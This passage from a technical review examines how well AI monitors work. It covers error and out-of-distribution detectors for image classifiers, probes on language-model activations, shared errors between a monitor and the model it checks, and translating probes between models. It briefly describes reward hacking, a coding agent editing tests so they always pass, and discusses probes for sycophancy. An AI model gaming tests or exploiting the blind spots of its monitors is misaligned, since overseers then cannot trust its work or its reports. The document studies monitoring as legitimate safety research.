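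The accuracies above explain these losses. Suppose the network that is right on 93.7% of familiar photographs is given 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes. It gets 630 of the familiar photographs and all 10,000 of the new images wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags only the new images, so its recall of the errors is about 94%. If the second group instead contains photographs at the second brighter level, the network gets 4,480 of them wrong. The detector still flags all 10,000, so recall falls to 88% and only 45% of the alarms are correct.

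A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images overstates the share of errors an OOD detector would catch when unfamiliar images are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs come from new classes, the network makes about 624 errors on the other 9,900, and a perfect OOD detector catches just 14% of all errors. That share also depends on the network, and would rise to about half if the network were 99% accurate on familiar images.

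Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, the top probability, the energy score, and ReAct combined with each of the last two. The ranking changed depending on whether the monitors had to detect errors or unfamiliar images. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images. ReAct's advantage was also easiest to see for errors. An engineer who picks a monitor from a table of OOD results may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. For the monitors that need a threshold, the researchers used the best threshold for each scenario, which an operator couldn't know in advance.

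The choice of target affects how an engineer should fit the monitor. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Those images are familiar, so they belong in the data used to fit an OOD monitor, but they lie outside the network's scope. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple box monitor raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with average precision unchanged at 0.68.

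Averly and Chao (2023) reached the same view independently in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They labeled each test image by whether the deployed classifier got it wrong, and tried several detectors on ImageNet classifiers with different architectures and training. No single detector was best at finding all three kinds of problem: new classes, errors on altered images and errors on familiar images. The ranking could also change with the classifier. The oldest method, which uses the classifier's top probability, often beat newer ones at finding errors. The better a classifier handled altered images, the easier its remaining errors on them were to detect.

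### Unfamiliar inputs that look normal to the network

Monitors can also use signals from the model to detect something about the input. Whether an image is unfamiliar depends on the training data, but many out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors use a classifier's activations or confidence, which depend on what that particular classifier learned.

Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so the two produced overlapping activations. Dogs would be unfamiliar to any network with that training data, but this network's activations hardly showed it.

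Confidence scores have a similar problem because a classifier can be unsure about familiar images. A photograph of a desk may fit several ImageNet classes, even though such photographs are common in the training data. When Li and colleagues compared familiar images that had several valid labels with images from new classes, confidence scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 classifiers, thresholds on output-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

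So even when the target belongs to the input, a monitor can miss it, whether it reads the model or only the input. The density models, for example, read only the input and failed to flag the house numbers.

### Whether models can predict their own mistakes

Whether an input leads to an error depends on the model, but a monitor may be able to predict the error without using anything from inside the model. If a model has private information about its own mistakes, it should predict them better than another model can.

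Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this on MMLU. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were right, once from the question alone and once from the question and the reply. These are the AUROCs:

| Model that answers | Model that predicts | Question only | Question and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
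| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When both models could see Llama's answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging them. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. A predictor that can work out the answer itself has less need for information from inside the model it is judging.

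Hiding the replies removes most of that advantage. Averaged over the two models, self-prediction then had an AUROC of 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743. Self-prediction may have a slight advantage, but with one pair of models the gap could easily be noise. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the two models predicted Llama's correctness with similar accuracy, 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. Accuracy is less informative than AUROC here, because a predictor that always expected Llama to be right would also score about 78%.

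Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B best predicted whether each model's answers were correct, and its lowest AUROC was on its own answers (0.794). Mistral-7B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.633, while Qwen3-8B predicted Mistral's with 0.844. In this test, the judge's strength mattered far more than whether it was judging its own answers.

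### One error predictor for many models

If self-knowledge matters so little, one predictor might work for many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. This Generalized Correctness Model, as they call it, takes the question, the reply and the name of the model that wrote it, and estimates the probability that the reply is right. For comparison, they also fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each on one model's record.

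The shared predictor beat the separate ones by an average of 2.22 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC (0.866 against 0.825), and it was better for all eight models. Each separate predictor was trained on only an eighth as many examples, which may account for part of the difference, though an operator who has used several models would also have those extra records.

The shared predictor also worked on models missing from its training data. For Phi-3-mini it had an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. For Qwen3-32B the two were almost equal. The predictor transferred less well to new questions. On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

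This seems consistent with Guérin and colleagues' finding that the ideal error monitor changes with the model. Their two networks could give different answers to the same image, but the shared predictor takes the answer as input. Whether a given answer is correct doesn't depend on which model gave it. In Guérin and colleagues' notation, a monitor that already has the model's answer f(x) needs only the correct answer Ω(x), which doesn't depend on f. When Xiao and colleagues removed the name of the answering model from a version of the predictor that used only the question and the chosen option, the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

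Which model is being monitored matters more when the monitor has to predict an error before the model answers, or when the monitor can't work out the right answer itself. An image monitor usually can't. If it could reliably recognise the sign, the engineer would use it as the classifier.

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons couldn't have found private information, because models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. In its tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

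If two models agree in this sense on 800 of 1,000 questions, a perfect predictor of the second model's correctness is right about the first model on those 800 and wrong on the other 200. It scores 80% overall and 0% on the disagreements, without any information specific to the first model. A predictor that has such information and is right 75% of the time on both agreements and disagreements would score lower overall. AUROC has the same weakness. If each model answers 600 of the questions correctly, the perfect predictor of the second model has an AUROC for the first model of 0.79 overall and 0 on the disagreements.

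Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on all the questions but also tested them on the disagreements alone. Training on the disagreements would have spoiled the test, since a probe could learn to predict whether the other model was right and then reverse that prediction. The probes read activations at the last token of the question, before the model had answered, and predicted whether the answer would be right. The target models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each target, they compared a probe on the model's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same question.

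The table shows the difference in AUROC, averaged over layers, between a model's own probe and the best probe on another model. In this version of the test, the other models also included the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Target model | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
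| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |

All three datasets consist of factual questions. Over all questions, only Gemma's own activations gave a consistent advantage, but on the disagreements, every model's own activations did better. Ashuach and colleagues summarise the gain as about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not five points of AUROC.

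The advantage disappeared on mathematics. On the MATH questions where two models disagreed, probes on a model's own activations scored 0.004 to 0.011 lower than probes on the other model's activations. Other models' activations were also usually better on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem comes from its structure, which any capable model can represent. The results at different layers fit this account. On factual questions, the models' own probes had no advantage in the early layers. An advantage appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and then grew.

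The private signal is weak, however. The largest gain in the table, for Gemma on TriviaQA, raised the AUROC on the disagreements from about 0.50 to 0.53. The test may also exaggerate the advantage, because another model's activations probably contain signs of that model's own success, which are misleading on every question in the subset. An operator's traffic also includes the other 80% of questions, where the gain mostly vanishes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that factual errors leave some trace in the model's own activations, but it offers little support for the idea that a fitted probe would catch many more of them.

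Much of what the probes detected seems to come from the topic of the question. When the researchers kept only names and nouns, probes on the factual datasets retained 54% to 75% of their performance above chance. A question about an obscure film is difficult for most models, and a monitor can detect that from the words.

### What activations add to the output

These probes had no access to the model's answer. In deployment, a monitor can also use the answer, its token probabilities and perhaps several sampled answers, so the activations are worth reading only if they add information that these sources lack.

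*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much activations improve an error predictor that already uses the question, the text of the reply, token scores and agreement between samples. On cybersecurity tasks that required Llama-3.1-8B to recall catalogue numbers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.004. On multiple-choice questions it raised the AUROC by 0.039, even when the predictor could use the full reply.

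The first figure partly reflects how little room there was for improvement. With the other model in the test, Qwen2.5-7B, the catalogue number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, because the task was to spot numbers that don't exist. Activations can therefore perform very well alone and still add almost nothing. The comparison is also demanding because it includes sampling several answers, which takes much more compute than running a probe. An operator without that compute would start from a weaker predictor.

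*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more specific kind of private signal in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. It finds that early in the reasoning, activations add little to comparisons between questions once a predictor has the difficulty of the question, but they still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty can't explain why one attempt at a question is right and another wrong, because it is the same for both, and a monitor that reads only the question would give both attempts the same score.

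### Errors that models share

Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the use of one model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

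However, whether a question causes a failure often depends on the model, even though the models that fail on it often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions from a graduate-level science test, although all 17 models compared on a mathematics benchmark failed on 5.2% of its problems.

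A text monitor that judges answers from its own knowledge is blind to mistakes it would make itself. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

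If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both models accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%, but halving one model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations with difference-of-means probes, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. The actual rates of shared acceptance were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic-regression probes, the rate was slightly worse for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%). A monitor from another developer therefore does not guarantee independent judgement, and an operator would do better to choose the more accurate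 monitor.

Reading activations didn't make the models' errors more independent either. Across 15 open models, replacing text answers with probes cut shared acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the text answers. Models evidently accept false claims partly because of the claims themselves, or because of training data that many models share.

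### Sorting the targets

Two further targets don't clearly belong to either the input or the model. The first is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a user calls a weak poem brilliant and the model agrees, the reply is sycophantic only if the model would have judged the poem differently without the user's opinion. Labeling a reply as sycophantic therefore means comparing two replies from the same model, and the same words could be sycophantic from one model but not from another.

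Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's behaviour has a private component of this kind. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The experiment did not test monitors for sycophancy, but probes for sycophancy transfer less well between models, as described in a later section.

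Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded. A coding agent might edit the tests so that they always pass. A reviewer can label this as reward hacking from the commands, whichever model issued them, so the label depends mostly on the transcript. Whether the agent meant to cheat or misunderstood the task may depend on the model, which is one reason to try probes for reward hacking.

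The table sorts the targets by how far the correct label changes when another model receives the same input.

| Target | What settles the label | How far it depends on the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The request and the operator's policy | Not at all, unless refusals count | Definition |
| Unfamiliar input | The training data | Not at all between models with the same training data | Definition; Li and colleagues show that a model's signals can still miss it |
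| Reward hacking | The agent's actions and the purpose of the task | Little once the actions are known; possibly more for intent | Reasoning only |
| Wrong answer, factual question | The model's answer and the facts | Differs between two models on about 20% of questions; own activations help slightly | Evidence from Ashuach and colleagues |
| Wrong answer, mathematics | The model's answer and the solution | Differs on about 25% of questions; own activations give no advantage | Evidence from Ashuach and colleagues |
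| Sycophancy | The model's reply with and without the user's opinion | Heavily | Definition, with indirect evidence from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* |

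## Whether internal-signal detectors for image classifiers work across architectures

Refitting a monitor to a new network helps only if the monitor's method works on that network. Researchers developed many image monitors on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Swin transformers are a variant of ViTs, and MLP-Mixers use neither convolution nor attention. An engineer who switches to one of these designs can recompute every statistic and threshold correctly and still get a monitor that does worse than guessing.

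### OpenOOD and its three architectures

By 2023, researchers had published many detectors, but they had often tested them on different images and tuned their settings on the test data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules. For ImageNet classifiers, they used 45,000 familiar images and five collections of unfamiliar ones, two in a harder "near" group and three in an easier "far" group. They tuned each detector's settings on separate images.

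On ResNet-50, the best detectors were ReAct, which caps large activations, and ASH, which removes an image's smallest activations and may rescale the rest. Their AUROCs on the far group were 0.937 and 0.957, compared with 0.852 for the top probability. On the near group, all three AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.79.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several of the strongest detectors on a ViT and a Swin transformer. Both models classify about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, against 76% for ResNet-50, so they expected better detection too, but they found no clear improvement. ASH and ReAct did much worse than on ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. This method subtracts the distance to the mean of all training images from the distance to the nearest class mean.

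They suspect that transformers showed no advantage because most detectors were tailored to convolutional networks. That is reasonable, but ASH also failed on a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC on the far group was 0.785, compared with 0.907 for the top probability.

### One detector on eight architectures

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a wider range of designs. Feature shaping means altering the activations before the last layer turns them into logits, as ReAct and ASH do. These are AUROCs for ImageNet classifiers, averaged over eight collections of unfamiliar images. ASH-S is the version of ASH that rescales activations. The last column is the researchers' own method.

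| Network | Design | Top probability | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | Optimised shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MobileNetV2 | Convolutional | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B-16 | Transformer | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| ViT-L-16 | Transformer | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
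| Swin-B | Transformer | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | MLP-Mixer | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| MLP-Mixer-L | MLP-Mixer | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

ASH-S was the best method on ResNet-50 but far worse than guessing on every transformer. On ViT-B-16, its AUROC was 0.19, and with a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of familiar images, it detected only 0.5% of unfamiliar ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.81, so the activations do help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images, but an engineer would need unfamiliar examples to discover that the score should be reversed.

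ReAct transferred better across architectures, performing nearly as well on Swin-S as on ResNet-50. On ViT-B-16, it raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77, but recall at 5% false alarms stayed at 26%, so the improvement came at thresholds that few operators would use.

### Negative activations and ReAct's premise

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) observe in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the activations just before the logits are never negative in ResNet-50 or MobileNetV2, but can be negative in ViTs, Swin transformers and MLP-Mixers.

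ASH-S computes its scaling factor from the ratio of the sum of all activations to the sum of the largest ones. For activations of 4, 1 and 1, the total is 6, which is 1.5 times the largest value. For 4, −3 and −2, the total is −1 and the ratio is −0.25, which no longer measures how concentrated the activations are. Negative activations could well explain the collapse of ASH-S on transformers, but confirming this would require an experiment that changed only the signs.

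ReAct also fails to limit large negative activations, because it caps activations only from above. With a cap at 1, an activation of 6 with a weight of 1 adds 1 to a logit instead of 6, but an activation of −6 with a weight of −1 still adds 6.

ReAct also assumes that unfamiliar images produce a few abnormally large activations. Djurisic and colleagues reproduced this pattern on ResNet-50 by comparing ImageNet photographs with pictures of plants. For transformers, Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that a large share of unfamiliar images had comparatively short activation vectors on a SwinV2 model (length is the square root of the sum of squared activations). This evidence is less direct, because a short vector can still contain one large value. It doesn't refute ReAct's assumption for transformers, but it gives little reason to assume that it holds.

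### Test images that were not unfamiliar

Some of the disagreement about detectors comes from faulty test data. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several popular collections meant to be unfamiliar to ImageNet classifiers. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57% of those from Species and 25.6% of those from Textures.

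ReAct's original test included images from Places, and on ResNet-50 ReAct flagged about 66% of them as unfamiliar. Only about 40% actually were, so at least a quarter of the Places images must have been familiar ones that ReAct flagged wrongly and the test counted as correct.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between architectures. In one photograph of a flying fox, a ViT recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, with enough confidence to accept the image. The weaker ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and its rejection was counted as correct.

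Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves to make sure it contained no ImageNet objects. They tested 11 detection methods on a large set of classifiers. Their results for 26 trained ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, show how much a detector's performance can depend on the network. The Mahalanobis distance beat the classifier's top probability on only 15 of the 26, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did so on 22.

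They also made 17 sets of synthetic images that any good detector should reject, such as plain black, white or grey pictures. A detector fails a set if it misses more than 10% of the images. On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance missed every black, white and grey image, while the top probability caught them all. On a ViT with extra pretraining, the Mahalanobis distance also caught them all.

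The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, even though the relative version had done well on natural photographs.

### Architecture or pretraining

When a ResNet is compared with a transformer, the two often differ in training as well as architecture. Some networks train only on ImageNet-1k, the usual dataset with 1,000 classes, while others first train on ImageNet-21k, which has nearly 22,000. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several architectures with both kinds of training. The table gives recall on NINCO, averaged over its classes, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

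| Network | Top probability, 1k only | Mahalanobis, 1k only | Top probability, 21k first | Mahalanobis, 21k first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (transformer) | 30.5% | 40.0% | 48.1% | 72.5% |
| DeiT3-B (transformer) | 32.7% | 36.0% | 38.2% | 46.1% |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 30.1% | 36.1% | 48.9% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 35.3% | 34.2% | 52.8% | 50.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-M (convolutional) | 34.7% | 37.5% | 49.3% | 37.1% |

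Without the extra pretraining, the Mahalanobis distance caught 34% to 40% of unfamiliar images on all five networks. With it, the range widened to 37% to 72.5%. The ViT improved greatly, while SwinV2 and EfficientNetV2 gained almost nothing, even though their top probabilities became much more useful. SwinV2 is also a transformer, so that type of architecture is clearly not enough to make the Mahalanobis distance work well. Architecture can still matter without the extra pretraining, since the method caught only 14% of the unfamiliar images on a ResNet-50.

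Training method also affects detection. DeiT3 is essentially a ViT trained by a different procedure, yet with the same extra pretraining data, recall was 46.1% for DeiT3 and 72.5% for the ViT. The Mahalanobis distance works well on a pretrained transformer when training happens to arrange the activations suitably.

ImageNet-21k includes some of the classes in NINCO, so a pretrained network may already have learned to recognise objects that are meant to be unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the overlapping classes with the rest and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped. Learning a class in pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it. The pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis distance missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often taking them for sea lions, although a version that classified all the ImageNet-21k classes recognised 92% of the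 seals as fur seals.

The detailed results for ReAct also don't divide neatly by architecture. Clipping improved the energy score's recall on 11 of 15 transformers and 8 of 11 convolutional networks, nearly the same proportion. Pretraining made a clearer difference. ReAct beat the top probability on eight of the nine classifiers pretrained only on ImageNet-21k, but on three of the 12 without extra pretraining. The plain energy score had almost the same split, so ReAct's weakness seems to come more from the energy score than from the clipping.

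A detector can perform very differently even on two models with the same architecture. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD classifies 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, and the one Bitterwolf and colleagues used classifies 80.4%, so their weights differ. On NINCO, ReAct's recall was 44% with the first and 2.6% with the second. The two studies averaged their results differently and may have used different settings, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. A published result on one ResNet-50 is therefore a poor guarantee of how a detector will perform on another that was trained differently.

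### Large pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues held the architecture fixed and varied the pretraining. They compared three classifiers built on ViTs of the same size: one trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, one based on DINOv2 and one based on CLIP. DINOv2 learns from unlabelled images, and the researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of it. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet.

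DINOv2 detected better than the ordinary classifier in every test. CLIP did better on the far group, but its results on the near group were unclear. These tests used only the top probability and the largest logit, because most other detectors don't work with CLIP in this form. On NINCO, the larger of two untuned CLIP models reached 33% recall with its best detector. A CLIP model trained further on ImageNet reached 61% with a detector that compares the direction of an image's activation vector with the average for each class.

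### Removing the length of the activation vector

That detector ignores the length of the vector, which causes much of the Mahalanobis distance's problem. Müller and Hein started with two transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With the Mahalanobis distance, the more accurate classifier, a SwinV2, had a recall of 42% on NINCO, while the other, a ViT, had 69%.

If each class's activations h followed the Gaussian distribution that the method assumes, with mean μ and shared covariance V, the squared length of a vector with around a thousand activations would stay close to

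‖h‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + tr(V)

where tr(V) is the sum of the variances. The ViT's activations behaved roughly like this. The SwinV2's lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. Images with long vectors got high suspicion scores whether or not they were familiar, and many unfamiliar images had short vectors and passed. Plain black pictures can pass for the same reason, because they often produce small activations.

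To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every activation vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. Suppose two classes have means at (10, 0) and (0, 4), and V is the identity matrix. A familiar image at (14, 1) has a squared distance of 4² + 1² = 17 from its class mean. An unfamiliar image at (1.5, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5² + 2.5² = 8.5 from the nearer mean, so it looks more normal than the familiar one. After the division, the means are roughly (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the images are at (1.00, 0.07) and (0.71, 0.71). The squared distances become about 0.005 and 0.59, so the unfamiliar image now looks far less normal than the familiar one.

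This extra step consistently improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance on 44 ImageNet models with various architectures and pretraining. With it, the best result on NINCO, a recall of 81.6%, came from ConvNeXtV2-L, a convolutional network, even though the method had seemed to favour a particular kind of ViT.

### Shaping functions learned from the network

Zhao and colleagues aimed for a method that adapts to each network's activations. They divide the range of activation values into K = 100 intervals. For each image, they add up how much the activations in each interval contribute to the top logit, which gives contributions I_1 to I_K. They then multiply each contribution by its own factor θ_k:

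new top logit = Σ_k θ_k I_k

The best factors, θ, would raise the average new logit for familiar images as far as possible above the average for unfamiliar ones. If a and b are the average contribution vectors for the two groups, this means maximising θ·(a − b). The researchers fix the length of θ at √K because larger factors would otherwise widen the gap without separating the groups any better. The best θ then points in the direction of a − b.

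An engineer doesn't know b in advance. But suppose unfamiliar images produce the same pattern of contributions, only weaker, so that b = r·a for some r below 1. Then a − b = (1 − r)a, which has the same direction as a, and the engineer can use familiar images alone:

θ = √K · a / ‖a‖

With two intervals and average contributions of 3 and 4, for example, the factors are 0.85 and 1.13.

The assumption held well on ResNet-50, where a and b pointed in nearly the same direction for seven of eight collections. Computing the factors from real unfamiliar images made almost no difference on most collections, but it would have raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 on ImageNet-O, which is deliberately difficult.

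Optimised shaping did not collapse on transformers as ASH-S did, and it had the highest average AUROC across the eight architectures, at 0.83. The practical gain is smaller than this suggests, because at a 5% false-alarm rate its average recall was 34%, compared with 30% for the top probability. It was slightly worse than the top probability on both MLP-Mixers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it had a lower average AUROC than the plain energy score, at 0.88 compared with 0.91.

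### Logit scaling

Logit scaling (LTS), the method that Djurisic and colleagues propose, needs no training data. It computes one factor for each image from the activations h_i before the logits:

S = (sum of all h_i / sum of the largest 5% of h_i)²

The monitor multiplies all the logits by S and then computes the energy score. Suppose two images each have activations that add up to 10 and a top logit of 2. If the largest 5% of activations add up to 1 in the first image and 5 in the second, S is 100 for the first and 4 for the second. The top logits become 200 and 8, so the monitor rates the second image, whose activations are more concentrated, as less familiar.

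Djurisic and colleagues varied the cut-off on five architectures and found that 5% worked best on all of them, so an engineer only has to set a threshold. But for transformers and MLP-Mixers, they had to add a step that replaces negative activations with zero before computing S.

Across eight architectures and four collections of unfamiliar images, LTS had an average recall of about 45% at 5% false alarms, compared with 38% for optimised shaping, though its average AUROC was slightly lower (0.84 against 0.86). The four collections include Places and Textures, so contamination affects these figures too. Djurisic and colleagues describe the loss of performance outside convolutional networks as slight, but that seems to understate it. LTS's recall was 80% on ResNet-50, 43% on ViT-B-16 and 22% on MLP-Mixer-L, where detection by top probability had a recall of 24%.

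### Tuning a monitor to each network

Monitizer, the tool by Azeem and colleagues, tunes monitors for each network instead of applying a single fixed formula. An engineer supplies a network and its familiar data, and can also specify a goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. The tool tries different settings for a monitor, using random search, grid search or the gradient of the goal, and keeps the best. It can do this for all 19 monitors in its library and recommend one.

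This approach uses the same search procedure for every network, but a ResNet and its replacement may end up with different kinds of monitor as well as different thresholds. The search also needs examples of what the monitor should catch. Monitizer can generate blurred, noisy or rotated versions of familiar images, but someone has to collect images of new objects.

Tuning for one problem can also leave a monitor weak against another. On a small network for handwritten digits, GradNorm, a monitor based on gradients, detected random noise better than the other detectors, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it scored every colour-inverted digit as more normal than the ordinary ones. In another run, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The one that detected the most rejected about 30% of ordinary digits. An engineer who could tolerate only 1% false alarms would have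 to repeat the search with a stricter limit, and a different monitor might well perform best.

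## Whether a probe fitted to one language model works on another

So far, each new model has needed a newly fitted probe. Some researchers want to translate the old probe instead. They argue that capable language models arrange many concepts similarly and differ mainly in which activation-space direction represents each concept. If so, a probe for harmful requests needs only a change of coordinates when the model changes, and an engineer can work out that change from ordinary unlabelled text. In 2024 Huh and colleagues called the general idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs they place close together.

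Translation would help most when an operator has the old probe but not the labelled conversations used to train it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) mentions cases where a company has deleted the data, cannot share it for privacy reasons, or never had it because an outside vendor owns it.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a mathematical reason to expect some success. Suppose two models produce identical logits for every input. Write h_A and h_B for their final-layer activations, and Λ_A and Λ_B for the matrices that turn these into logits. Then

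Λ_B h_B(x) = Λ_A h_A(x)

If the columns of Λ_B are linearly independent, multiplying both sides by its left inverse gives

h_B(x) = (Λ_BᵀΛ_B)⁻¹ Λ_Bᵀ Λ_A h_A(x)

so a single fixed matrix converts one model's activations into the other's. Real models agree only roughly, and probes usually read a middle layer, where the argument may not hold. It makes a linear translation plausible, but only experiments can show how good the translation is.

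Early experiments used models from a single family. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) mapped the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model into the activation space of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Without retraining, the smaller model's probe was about as accurate on the mapped activations as a probe trained on the larger model. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used learned maps to transfer changes in activations from one model to another, including changes that remove backdoors or make a model refuse harmful requests.

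A probe fitted to one model needs some translation to work on an unrelated one. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Although the two models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, the probes performed no better than chance.

### Rotating the probe

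The simplest translation treats the two activation spaces as the same shape turned to face different ways. The engineer runs the same neutral sentences through models A and B and saves one activation vector per sentence from each. After subtracting each model's average, sentence i has the vectors a_i and b_i. The engineer then looks for the rotation R that brings the two sets closest together:

minimise Σ_i ‖R a_i − b_i‖², with RᵀR = I

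Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so minimising the distances is the same as maximising Σ_i b_i · (R a_i). If the singular value decomposition of Σ_i b_i a_iᵀ is U S Vᵀ, the best choice is

R = U Vᵀ

(The constraint also allows reflections.) A probe with weights w_A on the first model becomes w_B = R w_A on the second.

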